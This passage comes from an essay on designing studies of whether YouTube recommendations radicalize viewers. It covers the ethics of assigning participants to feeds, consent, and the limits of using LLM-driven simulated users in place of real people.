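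For now, the extension is the only option researchers control. They could limit the problem of phones by recruiting people who watch mostly on computers, but the results might not apply to everyone else.

### Assigning people to a feed that may radicalize them

If the researchers suspect that personalized recommendations radicalize people, it seems wrong to assign anyone to receive them, especially people chosen because they are at risk. The usual defence is that these people would get the same recommendations anyway. The study adds no extreme videos, and two thirds of the participants get something else. Stray and colleagues suggest a similar limit for their own design, in which researchers might add only videos that are less extreme than what the platform would have shown.

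That limit is a drawback because removing extreme videos may not have the opposite effect of adding them. This design partly avoids the problem, since the personalized feed can escalate without anyone adding extreme videos.

The defence also doesn't cover everything. A chronological feed can contain more borderline material than a ranked one, so participants assigned to it might be worse off than if they had never joined. Researchers who survey participants every month may also learn that someone has begun to support violence, and they then have a responsibility they didn't have before. An independent board should review the results by group during the study and be able to stop it. The consent form has to say what the team will do if a participant seems dangerous, even if this makes some people less honest in the survey.

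Participants who know that the study is about radicalization may watch and answer differently, so full openness would spoil it. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that their recommendations will change, but not how, and to explain everything afterwards. Researchers should also avoid telling participants that they belong to a group "at risk", because that label is a prediction about a population and will be wrong about most of its members.

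### What simulated users can replace

Simulated users are most useful where an experiment on people would be unethical. To test how engagement affects recommendations, Stray and colleagues proposed an extension that secretly engages with extreme videos on a real person's account. A simulated user can do this without filling anyone's homepage with extremist videos. Simulated users could also serve as the main study's fresh accounts, which are used to check whether YouTube's software or library has changed.

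Sample size is less of an obstacle too. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 AI agents on X, which is more than enough for two groups of 245 but far short of 34,000. They argue that an agent's biases cancel out when the same persona appears in both conditions they compare. This works if a bias has the same effect in both, but a recommender reacts to what the agent does. Suppose YouTube recommends more extreme videos only to people who finish the mild ones, and the agent always stops halfway, unlike a real viewer with the same politics. The agent would see no escalation with either feed, so the comparison would miss an effect that real viewers experience.

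Agents also can't replace the survey. Morosini and colleagues deliberately gave each agent a fixed persona, so its views stay the same whatever it watches. A language model could be told to update its opinions as it watches, but the result would be the model's prediction of how people change, and the study is meant to test whether they actually do.
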